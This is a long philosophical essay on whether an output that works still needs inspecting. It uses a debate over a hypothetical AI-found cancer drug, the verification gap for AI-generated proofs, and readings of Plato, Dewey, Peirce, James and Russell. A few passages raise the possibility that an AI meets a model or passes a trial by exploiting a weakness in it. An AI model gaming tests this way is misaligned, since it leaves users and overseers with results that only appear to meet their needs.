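# If it works, does it need inspecting? The pragmatist objection and its limits

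## What does the objection claim, and why is it attractive?

The pragmatist objection holds that once a product has done what its users wanted (the code runs, the drug cures, the prediction comes true), there is nothing to gain from asking for the reasoning behind it or for a person who understands it. Supporters usually trace this position to pragmatism, the American school of philosophy that judges ideas by the results of acting on them, and in particular to John Dewey, whose own view was more complicated. Philosophers have argued over versions of it since Plato. The question became pressing in practice when AI systems began to produce proofs and programs faster than anyone could read them. In October 2026, a mathematician and a physician publicly disagreed about it, using an imaginary cancer drug as their example.

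### The dispute over the cancer drug

On 9 October 2026 Terence Tao, a Fields Medallist at UCLA, gave a public lecture at Caltech on AI's effect on mathematics. In his summary of the lecture in *Math 2.0* (2026), he argued that the field now puts too much weight on having AI solve open problems. He would rather use AI to sustain mathematical understanding, partly because that understanding helps keep applications of mathematics in line with the real world.

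*Verification Is Not Knowledge* (Jessica Hullman, 2026) retells the talk's most widely repeated thought experiment. Suppose an AI produces a cancer treatment with a formal certificate of correctness, which is a computer-checkable proof that a stated conclusion follows from stated assumptions. The treatment has also passed a phase 3 trial, the large comparison with existing treatment that usually comes before approval. But no human understands how the AI found the treatment. How comfortable would people be taking it?

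Tao's reason for asking appears in a report by the Chinese news site ITHome on a talk Tao gave at UCLA a week later. Tao said that people who hand their problems to AI lose the assurance that the solution is the one they wanted. Tao thinks the danger is fairly contained in pure mathematics, because software can check a proof, but worries more about power grids, air traffic control, drug development and chip design. In those fields, an AI could satisfy the mathematical model completely by finding a gap in it and still miss what people needed.

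The same week, the physician Vinay Prasad replied that Tao did not understand cancer medicine, because doctors already give drugs that they cannot explain. Prasad's first example is Adriamycin, a common chemotherapy drug. Prasad says anyone who thinks they know how it works has not read enough about it. Oncologists still debate whether docetaxel helps in prostate cancer by disrupting cell division or by interfering with the transport of the receptor for male hormones. No theory explains where ibrutinib and venetoclax work and where they fail. Prasad would not want an operation without the inhaled anaesthetic sevoflurane, but writes that nobody knows how it makes people unconscious.

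Prasad concludes from the list that doctors have found treatments that help through luck and trial and error, even though nobody can say whether medicine understands 50% of how the human body works, or 5%, or 0.05%. A positive phase 3 trial counts as the top grade of evidence, so every doctor would give Tao's drug and every cancer patient would want it. Patients already accept drugs with far weaker evidence, such as promising results from a smaller trial, from five people, or in some cases from a mouse or a fly.

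This description of what patients would do is hard to dispute, but it shows less than Prasad suggests. Tao asked how comfortable people would be, and Prasad answered a question about what they would choose. Prasad writes of such patients, "A drowning man will reach for the blade of a sword," which describes someone who takes the drug without being comfortable with it. Patients with advanced cancer also face an extremely bad alternative to the drug, so their willingness to take it is weak evidence about whether a healthy person would take an unexplained preventive pill.

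It is also unclear whether the two were talking about the same missing knowledge. The mechanisms of Prasad's drugs are unknown, but we know who developed and tested them. Hullman reads Tao's case as depending on the possibility that the AI got its treatment through the trial by exploiting a weakness in it. Prasad addressed that reading in a second post, *Can AI ‘hack’ a cancer clinical trial*, where he grants that trials can mislead but says most patients would still try the drug.

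Hullman, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, thinks people on Tao's side keep losing this exchange because they accept that understanding is separate from results, a state in somebody's head. Everybody agrees that results matter, so understanding then looks optional next to a cure, a requirement left over from when a person had to understand a problem to solve it. Defenders of understanding who accept this separation "immediately lose the argument", Hullman writes, and their opponents can dismiss them as nostalgic or as gatekeepers.

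Hullman answers that the complaint is mainly about what happens when something goes wrong, rather than about mental states. If a paper's authors cannot explain its claims, there is nobody to consult when those claims fail. Hullman calls what is missing accountability, which means being answerable for a claim and able to describe its basis and respond to challenges. Hullman traces the contrary intuition, that only correctness matters, to the "value-free ideal", a view dating from the Cold War era that ethical and social values have no place in judging what the evidence shows.

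The diagnosis seems right, and part of it helps the objector. This kind of accountability is valuable because of its results, since somebody finds the fault sooner or stops it from happening again. An objector can accept this and still ask how often it makes a difference. So people who care about results and people who care about understanding share the question of how examining a thing affects the results of using it. The answer could easily differ between an anaesthetic and a power grid.

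### Working outputs, inspection and the evaluation gap

A *working output* is a product (code, a proof, a treatment, a prediction, a piece of advice) that has so far done what its user wanted. The definition includes "so far" because nobody has yet seen how the product will perform in future uses.

*Inspection* means examining an output's reasons, inner workings or origin, rather than observing what happens when people use it. Reading a proof line by line is inspection, and so is tracing what a drug does inside a cell. A phase 3 trial is not an inspection of the drug, however carefully doctors run it, because they give patients the drug and count the outcomes.

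Inspection does not guarantee understanding. When a computer checks a proof written in Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs, it examines every step but may not help anyone understand the proof. Tao proposed a stricter standard at a Stanford meeting in the spring, according to The Stanford Daily's *Stanford symposium brings together Fields medalists and AI researchers* (2026). He said that the right measure is "whether someone can give a talk about it and take questions". The certificate in the cancer example would fail that standard even if every line were correct.

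The *evaluation gap* is the difference between how much people can produce, now often with AI, and how much of it they can competently judge. Some of the clearest figures come from mathematics. On 6 October 2026, three days before Tao's lecture, OpenAI released 722 AI-generated mathematical manuscripts. The Indian Express reported in *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask* that three were taken down the next day because a sign error in one invalidated a construction that the other two relied on. Of the 719 remaining main results, 300, or about 42%, had a version in Lean. Vaishnavi Sundararajan, a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology in Delhi, told the newspaper that nobody should release large numbers of unverified proofs and expect researchers to check them without pay, when the text may never have been meant for human readers.

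Fast generation widens the gap between producing results and checking them, partly through simple arithmetic. A language model can now produce a decent mathematical result within an hour, with little or no human help, according to *Mathematics of the Future* (Etingof and Gerovitch, 2026). Suppose a specialist needs forty hours to judge such a result properly. A model running day and night would produce 168 results in a week, and judging them would take 168 specialists working full time. A second copy of the model would require another 168 specialists. The forty hours are only an assumption, but the problem remains at any realistic figure because people can copy a model but not a specialist.

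Another, less obvious cause is that producing a result used to train somebody to judge it. A mathematician who had spent three years on a theorem could usually defend it afterwards, so there was at least one competent assessor. Tao notes in the lecture slides that, increasingly often, the person prompting the AI needs no special expertise to obtain a solution. Somebody else then has to learn to assess the result from scratch. Even experts are short of time. The Vietnamese news site Kiến Thức reports, in *Nhà toán học hàng đầu phải giấu ý tưởng*, that about a dozen results have come out in Tao's own area whose proofs he has not managed to read in full. Tao sees the same pattern across science. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that people can suddenly generate thousands of theories for one scientific problem, and that the bottleneck has moved to verifying and evaluating them, according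 to The Decoder's article *Terence Tao says AI drives idea generation cost to near zero*.

AI is also making some kinds of checking faster. Putting the proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, into a form that a computer can check took about 20 years of human labour. In September 2026 Anthropic's Claude did the same for Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, as The Indian Express reports. This speeds up only the check that each step follows from the last. Someone still has to check that the formal version matches what the paper claims, and Leo de Moura, who created the proof checker Lean, told the Stanford meeting that this will remain a human job. Drugs and economic forecasts have no equivalent of Lean, except for any part that someone has turned into mathematics.

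When competent judgement runs short, people might pay more for it. The economist Filipe Campante expects this in *AI being great at math makes human mathematicians more valuable, not less*, based on an experiment with readers of the German newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung*. Readers who had tried to tell AI-generated pictures from real ones afterwards trusted the news less, including the *Süddeutsche*, but they visited its site more and were more likely to stay subscribers. A trustworthy source became more valuable as trust became scarcer. News readers differ from people who need a proof or a drug assessed, so the result is only suggestive for them. The pragmatist objection offers an easier response to the same shortage, which is to need less judgement.

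### The argument in four steps

Laid out in order, the objection runs like this:

1. An output matters for what it does in use.
2. Use shows whether the output does it.
3. Inspection matters only as a forecast of use.
4. So, after success in use, inspection adds nothing.

The argument is coherent. If inspection is a kind of forecast, it is useless once the result is known, just as a forecast of yesterday's weather is worthless to somebody who was outdoors yesterday.

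The objection is attractive in large part because its supporters can ask anyone who still wants to inspect what would go differently if the inspection found something. If the inspector names a difference, such as the drug failing in older patients, doctors can check for it by treating older patients and counting the results. An inspector who can't name one seems to be defending a personal preference, and Hullman sees defenders of understanding falling into this trap. The challenge also has moral force, because inspection takes time and a patient with advanced cancer may die waiting for an explanation. And it suits a world with a wide evaluation gap, where very few people can judge how a program works but nearly anyone can see whether it did the job they gave it. People can then sort good outputs from bad ones by using them, without relying on scarce experts.

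Step 1 is hard to refute but decides very little, because it counts an output as working if it has done what its user wanted, whatever that was. Mathematicians may still see it as the natural step to attack. Sundararajan says that a proof has little value as an object, and that its contribution lies in the intuition and techniques that other researchers take from it. On this view, a proof nobody can follow has not done its job. The objector can agree, because an unreadable proof does not yet work for a user who wanted insight. The questions that follow therefore test steps 2 and 3: whether use shows what people take it to show, and whether inspection is useful for anything beyond forecasting.

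There is also an ambiguity in the phrase "after success in use". It might mean that the use is over. Then the conclusion is close to trivial, since nothing remains to forecast. More often it means that the output has succeeded up to now and people intend to go on using it, and for that case the objector needs a stronger claim. Write *S* for success in the next use, *R* for the output's record so far and *I* for whatever an inspection would find. The objector has to say that

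$$P(S \mid R, I) = P(S \mid R)$$

The objection claims that for someone who already knows the record, learning what the inspection found does not change the probability of success next time. Statisticians would say the record *screens off* the inspection.

The equation holds in one of Prasad's examples and fails in another. Anaesthetists have used sevoflurane for decades, and a new theory of how it works would barely change their confidence that the next patient will fall asleep. But Prasad also mentions patients who want a drug that has no phase 3 data for their kind of tumour. In that example, the drug is reasonable to try because it has a phase 3 trial in a different tumour and "a compelling mechanism of action". The prediction that it will help these patients therefore rests partly on knowledge of the mechanism. Prasad can consistently say that a mechanism is unnecessary after a good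 trial and useful before one, but it is hard to decide which uses a given trial has covered.

### The road to Larissa and the cup of coffee

The oldest version of the argument is in Plato's *Meno* (97a to 98a), from the fourth century BC. Socrates asks Meno to imagine a man who knows the road to the town of Larissa and guides other people there well. A second man has never made the journey and does not know the road, but has a correct opinion about which road it is. He will guide people there just as well. Socrates concludes that true opinion is no worse a guide to acting rightly than knowledge. Meno then wonders why anyone prizes knowledge more highly, and how the two differ at all.

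Socrates answers by comparing true opinions to the statues of Daedalus, the legendary craftsman whose figures were so lifelike that they ran away unless somebody tied them down. True opinions, he says, do nothing but good while they stay, but they soon escape from a person's mind unless he ties them down by working out why they are true. They then become knowledge and are stable. Socrates adds a little later that this is partly guesswork.

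Socrates concedes that the guide who knows has no advantage on the day of the journey, and he does not claim that knowing is nobler or more satisfying. His reply is about later days, and it stays within the objector's own terms, since the tether is valuable for keeping the good results coming. Plato does not describe how an opinion escapes, but it could happen to one of the guides. At a fork in the road, a confident stranger says that Larissa is to the left. The guide who has worked out why the right-hand road is correct can answer him. The guide with only a true opinion cannot explain why the stranger is wrong, and may well turn left.

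The reply has a weak spot, since stability can come from obstinacy as well as from reasons, and a stubborn man would also keep to the right-hand road. It also fits products less neatly than beliefs. A pill's recipe stays the same, and a program stored on a disk will be the same program next year, but the patients, the data and the people making the decisions change. For products, Socrates' point becomes the worry that an output stays the same while the conditions in which it worked do not.

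The philosopher Linda Zagzebski has a version of the objection that avoids this reply because it concerns only a product that already exists. *The Search for the Source of Epistemic Good* (2003) uses the example of a cup of espresso. A reliable espresso machine is valuable because good espresso is. But if a cup already tastes good, learning that it came from a reliable machine doesn't make it taste any better, and a cup that tastes the same from an unreliable machine is just as good. Philosophers call this a "swamping" problem because the quality of the product already includes any value its origin could add.

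Zagzebski was arguing against *reliabilism*, the theory that knowledge is roughly true belief that comes from a reliable process. If beliefs are like cups of coffee, a true belief from a reliable source is worth no more than the same belief from a lucky guess, and reliabilists cannot explain why knowledge is better than true opinion. She concluded that beliefs are unlike cups of coffee, not that knowledge is no better than true opinion. In her view, a person's relation to a belief is more like their relation to an act, and people value acts partly for the motives behind them. An objector who uses her coffee example accepts her premise but leaves out her conclusion. That may be fair for drugs and software, which are much more like coffee than beliefs are.

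Alvin Goldman and Erik Olsson defended reliabilism in *Reliabilism and the Value of Knowledge* (2009). They agreed that a reliable machine does not improve this cup, but argued that a person who got this cup from one is more likely to get another good cup, provided the same machine makes it. On their account, a good origin is valuable because of the cups that follow. This brings back the later day that Zagzebski's example had removed, and with it the use of inspection for forecasting, which step 3 allows.

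Tao's patient is like somebody waiting for the next cup. The people in the phase 3 trial have taken the drug and their results are in, but the patient deciding whether to take it has only a forecast based on those results. The forecast is good to the extent that the trial measured the right outcome and the patient resembles the people in it.

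## Did Dewey think consequences make inspection unnecessary?

Dewey (1859–1952) did not think consequences make inspection unnecessary, although he accepted most of the objector's premises. He thought we can judge whether an idea is sound only by its consequences, but that we learn very little from them until somebody has looked into the problem, worked out what the idea predicts and acted to test it. Supporters of the objection can still quote him accurately, and the passages that help them most are central to his philosophy.

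### The evidence for the objector's reading

Dewey (1920), in *Reconstruction in Philosophy*, describes ideas and theories as tools. A tool's value lies only in its capacity to do a job, which people learn about by using it. Even an elaborate and consistent theory remains a hypothesis to act on. An idea is sound if acting on it clears up the trouble that prompted it, and false if acting on it adds to the confusion. Dewey concludes that "the hypothesis that works is the true one."

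On Dewey's account, we verify a belief by what follows from it. He complained that older theories based the guarantee of a belief on something that came before it, and that in practice this turned truth into authoritative dogma. He wanted people to test even their most cherished moral and political beliefs by their consequences. Someone who demands to know the origins of a drug that already cures people could seem to be making the mistake he criticized.

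Dewey supplied a theory to go with the complaint in *The Quest for Certainty* (1929), which came from his Gifford Lectures at Edinburgh. He attacks the "spectator" theory of knowledge, which treats knowing as a kind of looking that, done well, leaves an already complete object unchanged. In the eighth chapter, *The Naturalization of Intelligence*, he replaces the spectator with a participant, who changes things and sees what happens. The true object of knowledge, he writes, "resides in the consequences of directed action".

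Dewey thought that recent physics supported this view. Werner Heisenberg had shown in 1927 that the more exactly physicists fix a particle's velocity, the less determinate its position becomes, and vice versa. To see an electron, an observer has to hit it with at least one unit of light, which changes its course, so even looking at the electron is a way of acting on it. The example has less force outside physics. Dewey himself says that the disturbance is insignificant for large bodies, and a programmer can read a program without changing it.

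An objector could argue from these texts that knowledge lies in the consequences of using a thing, while inspection examines where the thing came from and what it is like inside, all of which precedes its use. Inspection would then be a leftover from the spectator theory, and a consistent follower of Dewey should give it up.

The word "directed" is a problem for this reading. Dewey objected to spectators because they do nothing. An engineer who takes a pump apart to see why it never leaks is doing something to the pump and watching the result, which by Dewey's standards is a good example of knowing. In the same chapter, he says that the value of a conclusion "depends upon the method by which it is reached", and that working scientists judge conclusions this way whatever they say about their work. This is hard to reconcile with the view that origins stop mattering after a success.

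Dewey's remark still leaves the objector a way out, because it is about conclusions, and a conclusion about a product can have a different origin from the product itself. The conclusion that a drug prolongs life comes from the trial, while the drug may have come from a plant, a chemist's mistake or an AI. The remark commits Dewey to examining the trial, but whether he would also want to examine the drug depends on the rest of his theory.

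### An inquiry from start to finish

Dewey had worked in laboratories before he wrote about them. In *John Dewey's Logic of Science*, Matthew Brown (2012) counts 22 years in which Dewey worked at least part-time as an empirical scientist, mostly in psychology. Dewey used "logic" to mean the theory of inquiry, the study of how investigations succeed or fail. Brown explains that Dewey saw modern science as a more precise and systematic version of the practical problem-solving that artisans had done for millennia.

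Dewey gives his fullest account of inquiry in his 1938 *Logic*. One of his examples, a fire alarm in a crowded hall, shows the stages of inquiry.

1. **Unsettled situation.** The alarm sounds. Things may turn out well or badly, and nobody has yet framed a question.
2. **Stated problem.** Somebody takes stock of what is fixed. The fire is in a definite place and the exits do not move. The question becomes how to get people from their seats to the exits.
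3. **Hypothesis.** The facts suggest a plan, such as sending the back rows out through a side door.
4. **Reasoning.** Somebody asks what the plan implies. If the side door opens inwards, a crowd pressing against it will hold it shut.
5. **Experiment.** People act on the plan, perhaps after changing it, and what it predicted either happens or does not.
6. **Settled situation.** The hall is empty, and nobody needs to ask any longer how to empty it.

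The order of the stages is Dewey's, though the side door example is not. People examine something at nearly every stage, but not always the same thing. To state the problem, they examine the situation. Dewey (1916), in *Essays in Experimental Logic*, says that the only way out of a conflict between possible responses is through "careful inspection of the situation". At this stage there is no output to inspect yet.

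For Dewey, inspection happens during reasoning, when somebody examines the proposed idea in detail before anyone relies on it. Critics expected a pragmatist to care little about this step, but Dewey replied that his theory would be the last to deny that an idea needs "careful scrutiny and prolonged development". He compared the idea to a locomotive. Because a locomotive is only a means of getting somewhere, engineers can hardly take too much care in building it.

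The reasoning prevents some disasters, such as a crush at the side door. It also turns what happens afterwards into evidence, because people then know which results would count against the idea. In Dewey's example, running into a stone completes a piece of knowledge if the person had studied the evidence and predicted a stone at that spot. Without that thinking beforehand, the same painful collision is not in itself an act of knowing. A user who discovers that a program happens to have produced a correct invoice is closer to the person who hit the stone without predicting it.

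Dewey was also strict about when a situation is settled. In *The Supremacy of Method*, the ninth chapter of *The Quest for Certainty*, he blames many failures of thought on confusing the feeling of certainty with what he calls a "certified situation". People dislike doubt and will do almost anything to escape it, including jumping to conclusions and reshaping the evidence to suit their wishes. A patient who feels relieved on the first day of treatment may no longer feel doubt, but the tumour has not changed.

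None of this requires knowing how a thing works inside. A tester can work out what a device should do under load, and then apply the load, without opening the case. The pattern of inquiry shows that Dewey's idea of a test already includes some scrutiny, but it does not establish how deep that scrutiny must go.

### Warranted assertibility

Dewey used the phrase *warranted assertibility* for the status a conclusion gains when a properly conducted inquiry settles the question that prompted it. People are then entitled to assert the conclusion and use it in further inquiries. Dewey preferred the phrase to "belief", which suggests a state of mind, and to "knowledge", which suggests that the matter is closed.

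A warranted conclusion can lose its warrant because of a later inquiry, even if the people who first asserted it made no mistake. Dewey expected this to happen regularly, since every solution changes the circumstances a little and so helps to bring about new problems. In the preface to *Logic*, Dewey (1938) calls this connection between inquiries the continuum of inquiry, and says that as far as he knew only Charles Sanders Peirce had noticed its importance before.

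Success and warrant can therefore come apart. A lucky guess succeeds without warrant, and a careful forecast can have warrant and still fail. (Bertrand Russell doubted that consequences could confer warrant at all, since somebody must first establish what the consequences were.)

Warrant also belongs to a particular conclusion. Trials can warrant the assertion that docetaxel, one of Prasad's examples, helps men with prostate cancer, even if there is no agreed mechanism. Dewey describes a doctor in a similar position, who recognises a disease and treats it skilfully from long experience without understanding its cause or why the treatment helps. Dewey regards the skill as real but distinguishes it from conduct based on a grasp of principles, and he does not suggest that the doctor should stop.

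### What counts as working

Dewey's view differs from the objection mainly in what counts as working. In the preface to the *Logic*, he writes that consequences are necessary tests of a proposition, "provided these consequences are operationally instituted" and resolve the specific problem that started the inquiry. "Operationally instituted" means that somebody brought the consequences about on purpose, as part of the test. If a patient takes a new drug and recovers, the drug may not have caused the recovery. A trial with a comparison group is designed to produce a difference that the drug would explain. That difference must also bear on the problem people had, so a drug that only improves a laboratory reading has not yet worked for a patient who wanted to live longer.

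Dewey added another condition in a review of William James's *Pragmatism* (1907). Only the consequences that an idea itself predicts, when somebody applies it to existing conditions, count towards its truth. James, who made the movement famous, had discussed the Absolute, the all-inclusive perfect reality in which many philosophers of the period believed. He said that belief in it comforts people, and he was willing to call it true to that extent. Dewey would not go even that far. The comfort comes from accepting the Absolute, and a believer would feel it whether or not the Absolute existed. Dewey asks how a satisfaction that depends on taking an idea to be true could test whether it is true.

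Dewey also gave James the example of a person who drinks a liquid to test the idea that it is poison. The drinker falls ill, as expected if the liquid was poison. The illness is bad for the drinker, but only its match with the prediction bears on whether the idea was true. The same applies to welcome results. If a chatbot tells a worried user that a rash is harmless and the user sleeps better, the sleep is a benefit of the advice, but only the later course of the rash can confirm that the advice was correct.

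Dewey says an idea must satisfy the requirements of the problem, which include "public and objective conditions", so it isn't enough for the idea to serve the person who holds it. He compares the usefulness of an idea to that of a road, which people judge by how well it carries traffic, even if a highwayman finds it excellent for robbing travellers.

The consequences also include what the means use up or destroy. Dewey illustrates this in *Theory of Valuation* (1939) with the essayist Charles Lamb's comic story about the discovery of roast pork. After a house burns down with pigs inside, the owners touch the pigs, scorch their fingers, put their fingers in their mouths and enjoy the taste. From then on, whenever they want roast pork, they build a house, shut some pigs in it and set it on fire. Dewey says that if an end has its value regardless of the means, this method isn't ridiculous, because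 it gets the owners the pork they wanted. It looks absurd only when someone takes the lost houses into account and compares other ways of cooking a pig.

At the end of Lamb's story, a wise man discovers that pork can be roasted without burning down a whole house, and the gridiron follows. Until then the method had always worked, but more successes of the same kind could not have shown that the house was unnecessary, because every fire included one. An objector can fairly reply that cooking a pig over a smaller fire is also a test by consequences. But somebody had to examine the procedure and suspect that the house wasn't needed before anyone thought to run that test.

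Dewey argued similarly about politics in his 1938 reply to Leon Trotsky, which *Partisan Review* reprinted in 1964. He wanted people to judge means by their actual results, not by the end their users profess, however sincerely. The ends are open to revision too. For example, a family that works out the price of its roast pork may decide to have something else for dinner. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey's Moral Philosophy* describes his ethics as replacing the search for one ultimate end with a method for improving value judgements.

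A program may harm people other than its user. In *The Public and Its Problems* (1927), Dewey starts from the fact that dealings between two people can affect others. When these indirect effects are serious enough to need systematic attention, the people affected form what he calls a *public*. A program that cuts a landlord's heating bill by leaving the tenants cold works for its user, but Dewey would count the effect on the tenants among its consequences. He adds that the person who wears a shoe knows best where it pinches, even if the shoemaker knows best how to repair it. That seems a sensible division of labour for most products, because people find faults by using a product, while repairing it usually requires somebody who can look inside.

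Dewey's last restriction concerns timing. *Human Nature and Conduct* (1922) describes deliberation as rehearsing possible acts in imagination to see where each would lead. An act tried out in imagination can be taken back, but "an act overtly tried out is irrevocable". In *The Supremacy of Method*, he says that thinking defers only final action with irretrievable consequences, and that exploratory action goes ahead in the meantime. How much examination should come before use therefore depends partly on how much people can undo afterwards, so the objection is stronger where mistakes are easy to reverse.

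### Peirce and James on the long run

Peirce, who founded pragmatism in the 1870s, would have offered the objector less support. In *How to Make Our Ideas Clear* (1878) he defined truth as the opinion "fated to be ultimately agreed to by all who investigate". Dewey quotes this in the *Logic* as the best definition of truth he knows. The investigators include people not yet born, so present success cannot settle a question. A drug that has worked for ten years has survived ten years of investigation, but a community that refuses to examine it further ends the investigation before the question is settled.

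A year earlier, in *The Fixation of Belief*, Peirce had dealt with the stubborn traveller who was a problem for Socrates. He grants that a person can hold on to an opinion by tenacity and be content. But this method fails when he meets others who think differently and begins to suspect that their opinions are as good as his own. Peirce concludes that people need a method that lets something independent of their thinking settle what they believe, and that only science offers one.

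Critics accuse James more often than any other pragmatist of equating truth with whatever works. He did write that the true is "only the expedient in the way of our thinking". In the next sentence he added "in the long run and on the whole", explaining that an idea that fits all the experience in sight may not fit what comes later. By this standard, a quick success doesn't prove an idea true, though James does not say how long the run must be.

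Dewey defends James against the charge that he counts any agreeable belief as true. On Dewey's reading, James holds that a true belief must satisfy both personal needs and the demands of objective things. Belief in the Absolute is comforting, so it passes the first test. But Dewey says that if a belief must pass both tests, passing one does not make it partly true. Likewise, pleasing its users does not make a product partly effective if it has not yet been tried on the problem they bought it for.

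Dewey's version is the most practical of the three because it requires the least waiting. A doctor cannot wait for the long run or for the opinion that all investigators will finally share, but she can ask whether a trial has settled the question in front of her, act on the answer and remain ready to change her mind. Dewey is therefore the best pragmatist for an objector to cite, provided the trial really was an inquiry and the doctor would really revise her view.

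### Haack against Rorty and Stich

Some later philosophers who called themselves pragmatists came closer to the objection. In *Evidence and Inquiry* (1993), the philosopher Susan Haack called their position "vulgar pragmatism", with Richard Rorty and Stephen Stich as her examples. She thought they had given up the concern with truth and evidence that made Peirce's pragmatism valuable.

Rorty held that a belief is justified if people can defend it to their peers, and that there is no further standard behind a community's practices. Haack replied that if standards of evidence are only local conventions, meeting them gives nobody a reason to think a belief true. A person who saw them this way could follow the conventions for giving reasons but could not seriously be trying to find anything out.

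Stich went further in *The Fragmentation of Reason* (1990). He argued that the usual way of matching people's mental states to facts is only one of many, and that people inherited it without choosing it. He thought that once they realise this, most will see no special value in true beliefs and will judge ways of thinking by how well they deliver what people do value. In one of his examples, a man correctly believes that his plane leaves at a certain time, catches it and dies in a crash that a false belief would have saved him from. Haack replies that to believe something is to accept it as true, so nobody can seriously ask whether to believe it while being indifferent to its truth.

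Stich has a reasonable defence, because Haack's point concerns a person judging a single claim, while he was mainly asking how to compare whole methods of thinking. Someone can choose a quick rule of thumb over a slow, accurate procedure because it will serve them better over a lifetime, and still care about getting the true answer to each question they apply it to. The example of the doomed passenger supports his case less well. Dewey would call the belief about the timetable true because the plane left when the passenger believed it would, and he would treat the crash as he treats the illness of the person who drank the poison. People also don't know in advance which plane will crash, so a method that gets departure times right will usually serve them best.

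Rorty can be defended too. People can't compare a belief directly with the truth and can only offer reasons and answer objections, so it is unclear what someone seeking truth would do differently from someone seeking justification. He also kept what he called a cautionary use of "true". When we say that a belief is justified but perhaps not true, we use it to warn that a better-informed audience might find something wrong with the belief. This preserves much of Peirce's openness without his confidence that investigators will agree in the end.

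It also makes Rorty an odd ally for anyone who wants to do without explanations. If justification consists in answering one's peers, a result that nobody can defend is hard to justify. A trial report would still be a reason to take Tao's drug, but the AI's unexplained route to the drug would not be a further reason. This is close to Hullman's demand that someone be answerable for a claim.

Rorty admired Dewey enormously, but his essay *Pragmatism without Method* (1983) argues for dropping one part of Dewey's philosophy, the insistence on scientific method. Nearly all of Dewey's restrictions on what counts as working belong to that part, and without them "the hypothesis that works" can mean almost anything that is well received.

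### How much of the objection is Dewey's

The objection starts from the claim that an output matters for what it does in use. Dewey agrees, but he counts the drawbacks of the means and the effects on people who never chose the product as part of use. He also protests in the *Essays* that critics took "practical" to mean bread-and-butter usefulness, when the consequences could just as well be aesthetic, moral, political or religious.

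Dewey accepts the next claim, that use shows whether an output does its job, only when somebody has set up the use as a test, with a stated problem and a prediction that could fail. Two products might each have a record of a thousand successes and deserve very different degrees of confidence, because one record comes from a designed trial and the other from satisfied customers. So the record *R* in the objector's equation cannot be just a count of successes.

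Dewey rejects the objector's claim that inspection matters only as a forecast. He does think that ideas are anticipations, but he also thinks that inquiry gives people an understanding they can use as a general tool on problems they did not foresee. He says that the further an abstraction is from any particular experience, the better it suits the variety of things that may turn up later. Investigators also need some interest in knowing for its own sake. Otherwise they are already committed to a result when they begin, as a company is when it tests its own drug, and the commitment limits what they notice.

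Dewey disagrees most clearly in a passage of the *Essays* about reflection. Reflection gives people control over a troubled situation, and it also enriches the meaning of the things they deal with later. Dewey calls this enrichment a by-product, and says it may be "incomparably more valuable for living a life" than the control people set out to gain. Even an objector who calls this a matter of taste cannot claim that Dewey's considered view was that understanding is dispensable.

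So inspection can still add something after a success, and Dewey does not share the objection's conclusion. On Tao's drug, however, he would have agreed with Prasad that the first step is to let the patient take it. The phase 3 trial meets Dewey's conditions fairly well, since the investigators produced the results deliberately, said beforehand what they expected and addressed a problem that patients have. The idea's origin in an AI matters little, because Dewey wanted inquirers to follow up any suggestion that promised a clue.

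Dewey would not have said that something is understood just because it works. In *The Naturalization of Intelligence* he describes a factory worker who spends hours each day as an attachment to a machine. Physical science has changed the worker's life without a matching growth in understanding. Dewey saw this as a failure in how people had applied science, even though the machine worked.

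## Can anyone know that something works without inspecting something?

Before people can judge a product by its results, somebody has to find out what the results were. Bertrand Russell (1872–1970), the British logician and philosopher, thought pragmatists had skipped this step. He argued about it with James from 1908 and with Dewey from 1939. The dispute was about beliefs, but it matters for products too, because "this works" is a belief about a product.

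### Russell's regress

Russell reviewed James's *Pragmatism* in 1908, criticized the whole movement in 1909, and reprinted both pieces in *Philosophical Essays* (1910). He reduced James's theory to the claim that a truth is anything it pays to believe, and asked how anyone could discover that a belief pays. He later sharpened the difficulty into an infinite regress:

1. Suppose a belief has warrant because holding it has good effects.
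2. To know that it has warrant, a person must know what follows from holding it and what would follow from rejecting it.
3. The person must also know that the first set of effects is better than the second.
4. These are two more beliefs. If the theory covers every belief, each of them has warrant only if holding it has good effects.
5. Finding that out takes two further beliefs for each, and so on without end.

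Suppose a person accepts a belief only after its effects have proved good, and checking this requires two more beliefs that must pass the same test. If no belief repeats, the number that need warrant doubles at every round and passes a thousand after ten rounds. The person would never have a belief to start from.

In *A History of Western Philosophy* (1945), Russell challenges Dewey by imagining that someone is asked whether he had coffee with breakfast that morning. An ordinary person would try to remember, but a disciple of Dewey has to make himself believe first that he had coffee and then that he didn't, and compare the consequences. Even then he can't answer, because any statement about the consequences needs the same test. He also may not know how to rank the consequences if one belief leaves him contented and the other makes him keener to help the war effort.

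James could escape this by exempting the plain facts that people perceive. Russell replied that knowing that a belief works would then have to be almost too easy to be worth a theory, when it is very hard. He thought it far easier to find out whether Popes have always been infallible than whether belief in their infallibility has done good on the whole. Many French revolutionaries believed Rousseau's doctrine of a social contract. Historians can discover that the contract is a myth, but their judgment of whether the belief left Europe better off depends partly on their politics. James conceded the point about the Popes, but added that pragmatists "affirm nothing as silly as Mr. Russell supposes", as Russell recalled in *My Philosophical Development* (1959).

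The complaint about difficulty is weaker for products, because their results are often easy to check. Someone can see in a few minutes whether invoices are in the right folders, while reading the program that put them there might take days. The regress is harder to answer. An objector who says nobody needs to look at a program because it works is relying on a belief about what the program has done, and that belief must have come from somewhere.

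### Where Dewey stops the regress

Several philosophers think Russell misunderstood the pragmatists he criticized. John Kaag, in *Russell vs American philosophers and the attack on truth*, calls Russell's version of James a caricature. Tom Burke's *Dewey's New Logic* (1994) argues that Russell misunderstood Dewey's logic. As early as 1914, Denton Geyer complained in *The pragmatic theory of truth as developed by Peirce, James, and Dewey* that most critics of pragmatism were refuting James and his British ally F.C.S. Schiller on points that Peirce and Dewey had never held.

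The coffee example suggests that they are right about Dewey. If Russell did have coffee, there may be a dirty cup in the sink. The cup would be a consequence of having the coffee, while his contentment is a consequence of believing he had it. Dewey counted only the consequences that an idea predicts, so his test would be to look in the sink. Russell had drawn much the same distinction in *Philosophical Essays*. He wrote that scientists who say a hypothesis works mean that its verifiable consequences are true, and he accused pragmatists of meaning that the effects of believing it are good. Dewey's meaning is much closer to the scientists'.

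Russell's example of a general planning a battle has the same fault. Reconnaissance planes report the enemy's preparations, and the general acts on the reports. On the common-sense view, the reports are true if the enemy really made those preparations, even if the general loses. Russell thinks Dewey can't say whether the reports were any good until the battle is decided. But a report of guns behind a hill predicts that guns are there, and a second plane can check that, while the battle tests the general's plan.

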